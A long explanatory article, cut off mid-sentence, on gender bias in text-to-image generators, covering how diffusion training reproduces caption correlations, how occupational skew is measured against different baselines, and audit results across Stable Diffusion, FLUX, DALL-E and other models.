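# Gender bias in text-to-image models: how training data shape the pictures, and how fine-tuning hides similar bias in language models

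## How image generators learn from captioned pictures, and what counts as bias

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a new picture. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, made such programs widely available because it runs on an ordinary home computer with a graphics card. Later systems such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image work in broadly the same way. Researchers call these models gender-biased when a prompt does not specify gender but the pictures show one gender more often than some standard would suggest. The choice of standard matters because the same pictures can count as biased under one standard but not under another.

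The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies an occupation and a medium, but not the doctor's age, the colour of the walls, the light, or whether the doctor is a man or a woman. A photograph of a face can hardly leave all of these details open the way a written sentence can, and most viewers will see the person in the finished picture as a man or a woman.

An underspecified prompt leaves out a detail the picture must show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, pointed out that descriptions of any reasonable length omit most of what a viewer would see, such as where the light comes from or what counts as breakfast in that part of the world. Gender can be left out too, because English grammar does not require anyone to state it. Their example was "a boss addressing workers", which might well yield a boss with masculine features.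 They suggested that a system could preserve the ambiguity by drawing a stick figure or a person facing away, but someone who wants a photo of a doctor will rarely accept either. Otherwise the system has to fill in the missing detail, and they expected it to do so from correlations in the training data.

### Training on captioned pictures

Image generators are trained on pictures paired with captions, which usually come from the web pages where the pictures appeared. The first Stable Diffusion models used pairs from LAION, a family of public datasets that hold billions of them. The people who wrote these captions were often not trying to describe the picture. Hutchinson and colleagues illustrate the difference between a description and a caption with two texts for one portrait of Michelle Obama. The description has her "seated looking directly at us", while the caption gives her full name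 and year of birth and mentions Chicago. A caption doesn't have to repeat what anyone can see, so a clinic may put the words "our new doctor" under a photograph of a man. That pair ties the word "doctor" to a male face even though the caption doesn't mention gender.

Most models that researchers have examined for gender bias are diffusion models or close relatives. Building one involves defining a process that gradually turns data into noise, then learning a process that runs in the opposite direction (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Noise here means random numbers, and a picture made only of noise looks like static on an old television.

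Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, worked out the version behind Stable Diffusion. One step of training goes roughly like this. The training program takes a picture and its caption from the dataset. A separate network compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, which discards detail that the eye barely notices and saves a great deal of computing. The program picks a noise level at random and mixes that much noise into the grid. Meanwhile a text encoder turns the caption into numbers as well. The denoising network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. Since the program has just added that noise, it knows the right answer, and it adjusts the network slightly to shrink the error. Over many millions of such steps, training minimises the average of

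$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the compressed picture at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction.

Newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, use a variant called flow matching, though the difference matters little for gender bias. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes how the program mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $(1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$. The network learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the picture towards the noise. To generate a picture, the model follows this direction backwards.

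Gender enters both procedures through the squared error, although neither includes it explicitly. A network that has to guess under uncertainty minimizes this error by predicting the average of everything compatible with its input. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) states this property for flow matching, and it also holds for noise prediction. For example, a dataset might contain 100 pictures captioned "a doctor", 80 of men and 20 of women. When the noise hides the original completely, the caption is the only clue, and the best guess is a blend in which the men weigh four times as much as the women. With less noise, a jaw or a hairline begins to show, and the network can rely on the picture instead.

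If a model learned this perfectly, its new pictures of doctors would again be 80% men, because the goal of training is to produce new samples with the same distribution as the data. Real models don't match the data exactly, and settings that control how closely a picture follows the prompt can shift the proportions further. Still, the natural first expectation is that a generator reproduces the balance of the training pictures that went with a word.

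### From noise to one particular doctor

Abdulrahman and colleagues describe three main parts of current text-to-image models. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, for this step, while FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image use large language models. The denoising network then starts from a grid of pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided at every step by the encoded prompt. Finally, a decoder turns the clean grid into pixels.

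The same prompt gives a different doctor each time because the starting noise differs. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so repeating the seed, prompt and settings reproduces the same picture, while changing the seed produces a different person. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes the usual way to get five different pictures of tulips, which is to draw five independent samples of noise and run the same prompt on each. Although the samples all come from the same distribution, some lead easily to a picture that fits the prompt and others drift away from it. For the doctor, one can think of all possible starting noises as falling into two regions, one that ends in a man and one that ends in a woman. Training and the prompt determine how large each region is, and the seed determines which one a particular picture starts from.

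Gender bias also takes hold early in image generation. Diffusion models arrange the scene first and add details such as the texture of skin and cloth much later. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *Strike a POSE* that the first steps settle the layout, and that a gender the model follows in those steps tends to persist. When they switched the gender word in the prompt after the early steps, in the worst case only about half of the finished pictures showed the new gender. This fits how the models are trained, since noise hides the picture in the early steps and the model relies most on what usually accompanies a word such as "doctor" in the training data.

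In production systems, a language model may rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, as Abdulrahman and colleagues note. In their own experiments, a rewriter expanded a request for a cherry tree in winter to include bare branches, light snow and a pale grey sky. If a rewriter changed "a doctor" to "a woman doctor in her forties", it would set the doctor's gender before the image model began generating the picture. Pictures from a commercial service can therefore reflect the image model, the rewriter or both, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

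### Perceived gender

When researchers count men and women in generated pictures, they record perceived gender, the gender that a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) assigns to the person shown. In a photograph of a real person, perceived gender may differ from the person's gender identity, but generated people do not exist and so have no identity to compare it with.

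Most studies record gender only as man or woman, largely for practical reasons. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used DeepFace, a face-analysis program that gives each picture one of two labels. Official labour tables also divide workers into women and men only, so they have no figures to compare with a third category. As a result, androgynous faces get one of the two labels, and non-binary people cannot appear in the results, whatever pictures the generator produces. "30% women" in such a study means that the classifier labelled 30% of the pictures as women.

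To check DeepFace's labels, one of the two researchers looked through 50 of the pictures and agreed with 48 of the labels. This suggests that the labels are reliable in clear cases, though the researchers concede that one reviewer and 50 pictures make a limited check. DeepFace learned mainly from real photographs, and its accuracy varies with skin tone and picture style. Such errors could change the result for a job whose pictures are split almost evenly between men and women, but are unlikely to change it where nearly all the pictures have the same label.

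Counting the men and women in generated images also misses differences in how they appear. If a user asks for "a woman engineer" and gets one, a count can't reveal any bias because the prompt specified her gender. But she may be standing and smiling where a man would be working. Chakraborty and colleagues call such differences depiction bias, which has to be measured in other ways.

### Three baselines for one job

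Occupational skew is the gap between the share of women a model draws for a job and a stated baseline. It describes a set of pictures rather than any single one, and the set has to be fairly large for the measurement to be precise. Gupta and Brown estimate that when the true share is near half, 100 pictures of a job give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and 20 pictures give a margin of about 20 points.

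Studies measure gender bias against three baselines: an even split, with 50% women in every job; the workforce, or the share of women among people who hold the job; and the training data, or the share of women among pictures whose captions mention the job. American studies take workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Gupta and Brown used its averages for 2023, when women made up 87% of registered nurses and 22% of surgeons.

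Suppose a generator draws 100 surgeons, and women appear in 15% (an invented figure) of the surgeon pictures in its training data. The table shows the skew in percentage points for three possible outcomes. A minus sign means fewer women than the baseline.

| Women among 100 generated surgeons | Even split (50%) | US workforce, 2023 (22%) | Training data (15%, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | −12 | −5 |
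| 22 | −28 | 0 | +7 |
| 50 | 0 | +28 | +35 |

With 22 women in 100 pictures, the generator matches the American workforce exactly, but it is 28 points short of an even split and draws more women than its training pictures would lead one to expect. For nurses, even the direction of the bias can depend on the comparison. A result of 60 women in 100 is 10 points above an even split and 27 points below the workforce, so a critic could complain of too many women or too few.

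Using an even split between men and women as the benchmark requires no outside data. The argument for it is that a prompt which does not mention gender gives no reason to favour one, and someone who wants a single picture of a nurse is not asking for workforce statistics. However, a set of a hundred nurses that included fifty men would misrepresent American hospitals. Gupta and Brown report both the distance from 50% and the gap from the workforce. They recommend the comparison with labour data because an even-split measure alone conceals departures from reality. Whether a developer should aim for an even split or match the workforce is partly a question of values, so measurement cannot settle it.

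The workforce baseline involves choices. The Bureau's tables have no row for "doctor". For 2025 they give 25.9% women among surgeons and 41.7% among "other physicians", and no percentage for emergency physicians or radiologists, whose numbers are small. If a generator drew women in 30% of its pictures of "a doctor", that share would be above the figure for surgeons and below the figure for other physicians. The gap between categories is wider for "cleaner". Gupta and Brown used 46%, a weighted average of janitors (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). They warn that the right figure depends on which of these the word brings to mind.

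The choice of year also matters. The share of women among surgeons rose from 22% in the 2023 figures to 25.9% in the 2025 figures, while the share among registered nurses stayed at 87%. Some of the rise among surgeons may be noise, since the figures come from a household survey and the category represents only about 73,000 people. The 2025 averages also lack October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, and the Bureau does not consider them strictly comparable with other years. All these figures are American and may be quite wrong for a user in another country.

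Gupta and Brown call the difference between a model's output and the workforce an "amplification gap", but a model that faithfully copied its training pictures could still show such a gap if those pictures differed from the workforce. Showing that the model itself exaggerates requires comparing its output with its training data. Researchers can do this for early versions of Stable Diffusion, because LAION is public, but mostly not for commercial models whose developers keep their data private. Even with the data, researchers must decide which captions count as being about a surgeon, for example.

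## What image generators draw when asked for a doctor, a nurse or another worker

Researchers audit image generators to measure which gender they draw for a job. They choose jobs, write prompts that don't specify gender, generate many pictures with each prompt, label the perceived gender of the people shown, and compare the share of women with a baseline. Most audits since 2022 have found that generators draw more men than women over a wide range of jobs, and that they draw nurses mainly as women. Results for particular models and jobs differ, sometimes widely, partly because researchers carried out the audits in different ways.

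### How an audit works and where it can mislead

An overall figure such as "76% men" depends on the list of jobs. Even a generator that copied the workforce exactly would draw a high share of men if the list were all building trades. Gupta and Brown allowed for this by choosing ten jobs that men have historically done, such as pilot and mechanic, and ten that women have, such as librarian and nurse. By their workforce figures, the twenty jobs average 50% women, so a generator that matched the American workforce would draw about as many women as men for these jobs.

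A job title may also cover several kinds of work. The American labour category that matches "scientist" is 48% women, but it includes both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). For "cleaner", the models drew women in only 8% to 20% of the pictures. That is below the real share among both janitors and housekeepers, so the direction of the result is the same whichever job is used for comparison.

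Researchers need prompts that produce pictures they can label. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, who studied hospital jobs in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. They also added words about ultra-realistic photography, because 5 of 100 trial pictures had looked like illustrations. Such additions may themselves shift the gender balance. Gupta and Brown used five phrasings, including "a headshot of a surgeon" and "a person working as a surgeon", so that their results would depend less on any one of them.

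More pictures narrow the margin of error, provided they are independent. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds with every phrasing, so their 100 pictures of each job start from only 20 patterns of noise. If a pattern tends to produce a man whatever the phrasing, the 100 pictures hold less information than 100 independent ones would, and the margin is wider than the 10 points Gupta and Brown calculated.

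People or programs can assign the labels. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled all 15,000 of their pictures by hand and found no androgynous figures. They replaced 68 pictures that showed a man and a woman together or nobody. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues generated 3.2 million pictures for *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), too many to label by hand. They used one program to outline each person and a second, which accepts pictures and text, to choose between "female", "male" and "unclear". The second program received only the part of the picture inside the outline, which reduced the influence of the surroundings on the label. On 229 pictures that people had already labelled, it chose the right label 228 times.

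DeepFace, the program Gupta and Brown used, looks less dependable. They ran it with a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face. Their check of 50 pictures probably included only two or three nurses. The results for nurses are also hard to believe. DeepFace labeled 40% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a 2023 version, as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues generated 500 nurses with the same model and saw no men.

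The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium conflict too. DeepFace labelled 42% of the model's nurses as men, whereas Girrbach and colleagues found about 96% women in nursing jobs, averaged over five models that included this one. Even if the other four drew only women, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium must have drawn at least 80% women to produce that average. The studies differed in settings and in some prompts, but the most likely explanation is that DeepFace labels many generated women as men.

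In published audits, how biased the pictures appear has depended on what they were compared with. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports that 69% of generated eye doctors were men, well above half but slightly below the 73% in the American profession. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared 100 pictures per specialty with practicing physicians and with residents, who are still in training. The pictures partly matched the practicing physicians, but in most specialties they included significantly fewer women than the resident group.

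### The first audits

The audits of 2022 and 2023 mainly tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that ordinary prompts about jobs, traits or objects produced stereotypes whether or not the prompts mentioned gender or race, according to *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), Stanford HAI's policy brief on their work. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues covered 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

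The best-known figure comes from Bloomberg's audit of Stable Diffusion, published in June 2023. Its reporters generated 300 faces for each of seven well-paid and seven poorly paid jobs, according to *Stable Biases*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Only 7% of the "doctor" pictures showed women, when women made up 39% of American doctors, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*. That share has since risen to 43.6%, according to *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026).

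*Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) compared images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 with labour statistics. All three generators underrepresented women, and the bias was stronger than in the workforce or Google's image results.

### Nurses as women, surgeons as men

The hospital study by Vandewiele and colleagues, from September 2025, covers five newer models that stood near the top of a public ranking at the time, plus the older SDXL for comparison. All six are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them at home, which rules out a hidden rewriter. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of five jobs and five versions of the prompt. The table gives the number of women with the plain prompt, such as "a portrait of a nurse".

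| Women in 100 pictures | Nurse | Cardiologist | Surgeon | Hospital director | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 (2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiDream-I1-dev (2025) | 100 | 1 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 100 | 10 | 83 | 80 | 96 |
| SDXL (2023) | 100 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 18 |

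Across all versions of the prompt, the six models produced 3,000 pictures of nurses, none of which showed a man. About 13% of American registered nurses are men, so pictures matching that workforce would have included about 390 men. For surgeons, five of the models drew between 0 and 2 women in 100, although about a quarter of American surgeons are women.

FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs, is the clear exception. It drew mostly women as surgeons, hospital directors and paramedics, but 90 of its 100 cardiologists were men. Vandewiele and colleagues did not test why. The model favours women less outside the hospital. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five models on 151 occupations and found that FLUX.1-dev drew almost as many men as women when a plain English prompt named the job. With the other prompts, which described the job or asked for a group, it favoured women.

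The other four versions of the hospital prompt each added one word: "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". "Beautiful" had the most consistent effect. Excluding nurses, it raised the number of women in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and job, and the other six had no women with or without it. The number of women rose from 18 to 80 among SDXL's paramedics and from 1 to 50 among Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's hospital directors.

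Vandewiele and colleagues also conclude that "corporate" favours men, but their counts support this mainly for FLUX.1-dev, where the number of women among surgeons fell from 83 to 33. With SDXL, the word slightly raised the number of women in all four jobs, and with HiDream-I1-dev it raised the number among hospital directors from 28 to 75. None of the words made much difference with Qwen-Image, which drew no women outside nursing except 33 paramedics when the prompt included "beautiful" and one cardiologist when it included "aesthetic".

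### A general lean towards men

Five hospital jobs are too few to show whether a generator only follows the stereotype of each job or also leans towards men whatever the prompt. Girrbach and colleagues used 575 occupations from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places and 500 objects. They put each into a prompt about "a person" or a similar word such as "a colleague". Two FLUX models and three versions of Stable Diffusion (3 Medium, 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large) each produced 200 pictures per prompt. The researchers then removed pictures that showed both men and women, or nobody whose gender the program could recognise, which left about 2.3 million.

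Occupations gave the most extreme results. Most produced almost only men, a smaller number produced almost only women, and few fell in between. Women appeared in about 1% of the pictures for construction, woodworking and railway jobs, but in about 90% for social work and veterinary jobs. Three of the five models drew mostly women as dentists, although only about 40% of American dentists are women. The models may have associated the word "dentist" with dental hygienists and dental assistants, more than 90% of whom are women.

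The pictures from everyday prompts also followed gender stereotypes. Women appeared in about 88% of the pictures of baby care and 68% of laundry, but only 8% of car maintenance and 3% of lawn mowing. For objects, with prompts such as "a person and a pillow", the most common share of women was about 40%. Prompts about places produced a much larger share of men, about 68% even for schools, the group of places with the most women. There is no obvious reason for several hundred ordinary places to produce a strong majority of men, so this result suggests a general male default.

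Comparing the pictures with the workforce can separate a default towards men from the exaggeration of stereotypes. Official figures exist for 365 of the occupations. Men are the majority in 187 of them and women in 178. Models that only exaggerated stereotypes would enlarge both kinds of majority, while models that only favoured men would enlarge the men's majorities and shrink the women's. The table shows how often each model enlarged a majority, calculated from the shares that Girrbach and colleagues report.

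| Model | Enlarged the majority in jobs mostly done by men | Enlarged the majority in jobs mostly done by women |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 86% | 61% |
| FLUX Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

Neither explanation fits these figures alone. Every model enlarged most of the men's majorities, but it also enlarged a good many of the women's. A simple curve can combine the two effects. If $w$ is the share of women in the workforce and $d$ the share in the pictures, one can write

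$$\log\frac{d}{1-d} = a + b\,\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A negative $a$ lowers the share of women in the pictures for every job, while a $b$ above 1 pushes jobs further from an even split in the direction they already lean. With the invented values $a=-1$ and $b=2$ (none of these studies fitted such a curve), a job with 22% women in the workforce has 3% in the pictures, one with 48% has 24%, and one with 87% has 94%. Gupta and Brown found this kind of shift from near balance to mostly men for scientists, of whom women make up 48% in the workforce and between 1% and 18% in the pictures.

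Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and DeepFace labelled 76.4% of them as men. It labelled 57.6% as men even in the ten jobs that women have historically done. Women hold 82% of American social work jobs but made up 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. If these labels are right, the models' tendency to draw men is often stronger than the stereotype that a job is women's work.

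The doubtful results for nurses weaken that conclusion. If DeepFace labeled 15% of generated women as men and made no mistakes with men, the true share of men in the ten jobs would be 50%, and the reversal would disappear. An error of that size would produce about two wrong labels in a sample of 50 pictures, which is how many the researchers found in their check. The overall majority of men is much less doubtful, because the same correction lowers it only from 76% to about 72%.

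Klassert and colleagues compared their pictures with figures from the German Federal Employment Agency and found that the models did not exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models drew a smaller share of men than the agency's figures show. However, they compared broad sectors rather than single jobs, and sector averages can hide bias in individual jobs. For example, a model that drew only men for half the jobs in a sector and only women for the other half would still match a balanced workforce.

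### Whether newer versions improve

Gupta and Brown tested successive versions of Stable Diffusion with the same jobs, prompts, seeds and classifier, DeepFace, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the absolute levels. DeepFace may still classify pictures from some versions more accurately than pictures from others.

| Stable Diffusion version | Men in all pictures | Average distance from an even split (points) | Average gap in the share of women from the US workforce (points) |
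|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |

The share of men rose up to SDXL and then fell. 3 Medium is closer to the workforce than version 1.5 but no closer to an even split. The fall came almost entirely from jobs that women have historically done, where the share of men dropped from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in 3 Medium. In jobs that men have historically done, it stayed at about 95%. For pilots, it was 98%, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. 3 Medium seems less inclined to draw men by default, but it still follows stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

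Other model families show no steady progress either. In the hospital study, the two most recent models, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1, drew the fewest women outside nursing. Girrbach and colleagues did not find larger models noticeably less biased than smaller ones. Klassert and colleagues measured how far the pictures for each job were, on average, from an even gender split, on a scale where 0.5 means that every job has only one gender. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195, practically the same as the 0.198 that an earlier study found for DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381, compared with 0.362 for an older version.

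Those DALL-E scores may reflect little real skew. Klassert and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt. If they calculated the distance separately for each prompt, choosing the gender in each picture by a fair coin toss would give an average distance of about 0.19.

### The generators in ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney

Commercial services are harder to audit because a company can rewrite prompts and can also change the model without notice. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, 2026) used Midjourney to generate one picture for each of 67 occupations, and 82.1% of the pictures showed men. One picture per job is too few to show the gender balance for that job, but the 67 together give a fair idea of the overall lean. Midjourney drew a woman for eleven jobs, including nurse, florist, flight attendant and cheerleader. Official workforce figures exist for eight of the eleven,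 and women are the majority in seven of those. The exception is newscaster, whose nearest official category is 41.1% women.

The British GP Sati Heer-Stavert got a similar result from ChatGPT in December 2025. He requested headshots of doctors in eight specialties, once each for "NHS", "UK" and "US" doctors, as BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* reports. All six pictures for obstetrics and gynaecology and for paediatrics showed women, and the other 18 showed men. Women are a majority in those two specialties in both countries, but they make up about 40% of specialists overall in Britain. If a generator draws the more common gender nearly every time, it leaves out most minorities of that size. The sample is tiny, but *Seeing Is Believing?* found women underrepresented in a larger comparison too. Across 30 specialties, women made up 21% of the doctors from Microsoft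 Designer and 14% of those from Deep AI, compared with 53% in the English health service.

Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Women made up 20% of the programmers it drew, 30% of the firefighters and 35% of the cleaners, somewhat more than with the Stable Diffusion versions, but none of the construction workers. With so few pictures, most of these shares could be off by about 20 percentage points.

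Image generators can differ sharply on the same job. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, asked four of them for pictures of people in ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, using the versions available in July 2025. Two anaesthesiologists labelled the pictures. Averaged over the ten roles, women made up 11% of the individual portraits from DALL-E 3, 30% from Gemini, 42% from Leonardo and 44% from Midjourney. For the head of an anaesthesia department, DALL-E 3 drew 2% women and Midjourney 56%. For an anaesthesia technician, DALL-E 3 drew 14% women and Leonardo 95%.

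The low figure for DALL-E 3 is puzzling, because Klassert and colleagues found that it drew close to equal numbers of women and men over 151 jobs. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a study of critical care doctors, found that DALL-E 3 drew a higher share of women than Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. The choice of jobs may explain part of the difference. DALL-E 3 also rewrites prompts automatically, so two teams that enter similar words may be testing different final prompts.

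The male default may not extend to prompts without a job. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the versions current in late January 2026. Balestri generated 1,600 pictures with each model, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Gemini produced 93.7% women, while GPT Image produced 70.6% men. The gender labels came from the face-analysis software DeepFace. If it tends to mistake women for men, the true share of women from Gemini would be even higher.

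Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, coded pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL by hand and also found more women than men for "person", but fewer women for "competent person". The share of women a generator draws for "a person" is therefore a poor guide to the share it will draw for "a doctor".

### Race

Most of these generators also draw mainly white people, although studies use different categories, so their figures are not directly comparable. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share that DeepFace labelled as white rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Klassert and colleagues found white shares from 43% (DALL-E 3) to 91% (Playground v2.5) with English job prompts, and Balestri found about 96% in both commercial models when the prompt named no job. Dark skin appeared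 in only about 3% of the pictures that Beldagli and colleagues examined. As with gender, the balance can depend on the job. Bloomberg found too many darker-skinned people among Stable Diffusion's low-wage workers. A small change in the prompt can also matter. In Heer-Stavert's test, all eight "UK" doctors appeared white, while all eight "NHS" doctors appeared to belong to ethnic minorities.

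## How wording and language change the gender drawn

A prompt that doesn't specify gender can still make a model more likely to draw a man or a woman. In the hospital study, adding "beautiful" to the prompt usually led to more pictures of women. Settings, objects, grammar and the prompt's language can have similar effects.

### Gender in the encoded prompt

The text encoder turns each text into an embedding, which is a position in a space with many dimensions. CLIP's training places captions near their pictures. If most pictures captioned "nurse" showed women, the word should lie closer to pictures of women than of men.

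*LightFair* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion's text encoder places "CEO" closer to the average picture of a man in that job, and "nurse" closer to the average picture of a woman. The researchers measured the difference between these two distances for 80 jobs and generated 500 pictures of each. The larger the difference, the more the pictures favored one gender. Retraining the encoder to even out the distances made the pictures less one-sided, so the encoder probably helps cause the skew. The researchers also conclude that the denoising network enlarges the skew, but this is less certain because they compared distances between texts with distances between pictures, and the two may not share a scale.

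*FAIRT2V* (2026) describes the same link in text-to-video models. For prompts such as "a nurse is working", the share of women in the videos closely followed the gender leaning of the encoded prompt.

When the text encoder is a large language model, it usually first reads a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for interpreting and expanding the user's words. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators that work this way, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older kinds of encoder. It combined gender, age, ethnicity and appearance into one skew score, excluding any attribute the prompt specified. The generators with language models scored higher on average, and Qwen-Image scored highest. Scores also rose as prompts became more detailed.

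These generators also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show that the language model is responsible. Park and colleagues ran a more informative test within the generators. When they removed the system prompt, the embeddings of neutral job prompts became less associated with gender. They also had the language model turn the embeddings back into text, which often contained gendered words that the user had not written. This text matched the pictures on demographic attributes 64% of the time, which is modest because two sets made up mostly of men would often match by chance.

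### Settings and objects

If a prompt says only "a person", the objects and setting are the main clue to gender. Girrbach and colleagues found women in about 77% of the pictures that paired a person with jewellery, but in 26% of those with vehicles and 7% of those set in car-related places. Changing "a person" to "someone" or "a colleague" made no significant difference to the gender drawn.

A job title is a much stronger clue, and a new setting may not outweigh it. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this with 92 jobs and three kinds of prompt. The prompts gave the worker no setting ("a photo of a nurse"), a place and activity that fit the job, or an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image produced 66,240 pictures, and a language model that accepts images then labelled them.

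All four models drew women in 99% of their pictures of nurses, and the share varied by at most 5 percentage points between the three kinds of prompt. Depending on the model, they drew men in 94% to 100% of their pictures of mechanics and 98% to 100% of their pictures of politicians. However, the researchers picked these examples to illustrate persistent associations, so we can learn little from them about jobs for which a model draws a mixture of men and women, where a setting has more room to change the proportions.

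Kolli and colleagues also measured how uniform the pictures were across 30 attributes, including gender, clothing and camera angle. Their score is

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log n}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the label shares and $n$ the number of possible labels. It is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when the same label always appears. Unrelated settings raised the score from 0.452 to 0.499 when the researchers pooled all jobs, but lowered it from 0.724 to 0.694 when they scored each job separately and took the average.

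The two results are compatible. If the pictures showed only men for half the jobs and only women for the other half, each job would score 1 for gender, but the pooled pictures would score 0. Unrelated settings therefore made the pictures of different jobs more alike, but did not, on average, make the pictures within each job more uniform.

When the researchers reworded the prompts or swapped one place or activity for another of the same kind, 93.3% of the associations between jobs and labels did not change significantly. This is weak evidence of stability, because the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the pictures without a setting, and changes in such rare labels are hard to detect.

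### Grammatical gender

English nouns such as "guard" have no grammatical gender, but the French *une sentinelle* is feminine even when the guard is a man. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, used such words to separate grammar from stereotype. For each of French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, they collected 40 nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the usual image of the person. These include *sentinelle*, since people usually picture a guard as a man, and the German *Wildfang* ("tomboy"), which is masculine although it describes a girl.

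DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro drew each noun from prompts in its original language, in English and in Chinese. English and Chinese both lack grammatical gender. The table gives the share of men, averaged over the languages and models, based on the shares that Saeed and colleagues report.

| Men in the pictures | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nouns with a female stereotype | 23% | 32% | 74% |
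| Feminine nouns with a male stereotype | 65% | 80% | 62% |

In English and Chinese, the pictures follow the stereotype. In the original languages the pattern reverses, and masculine nouns produce more men than feminine ones. Poorer understanding of languages other than English would not explain the reversal, because it should also have weakened the stereotype in Chinese. Articles and adjectives in the prompts also took the noun's gender, so the effect comes from the grammar of the whole sentence and not only from the noun.

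Feminine grammar had far less influence than masculine grammar. Compared with English, it raised the share of women by only about 3 percentage points on average, and sometimes it lowered it. For example, DALL-E 3 drew women in 25% of the pictures for feminine German nouns but in 53% for their English translations. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have worked harder to balance the results of English prompts, though they can't confirm this from their data.

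### Nine languages and four kinds of prompt

Most job titles don't contradict their stereotype, and users of gendered languages have several ways to name a job. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built a benchmark called MAGBIG to compare them. It covers 150 jobs and 20 adjectives in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Native speakers checked the translations. There are four kinds of job prompt:

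- The direct prompt names the job. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish use the generic masculine here, a masculine form that can also refer to people of unspecified gender.
- The indirect prompt describes the work, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession".
- The feminine prompt uses the explicitly female form, such as *Doktorin* for a woman doctor.
- The gender star, used only in German, puts an asterisk between the masculine form and the feminine ending to include everyone.

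Five multilingual models produced 100 pictures with a visible face for each prompt, more than 1.8 million in all. Friedrich and colleagues scored skew by the average distance from an even split, as Klassert and colleagues did:

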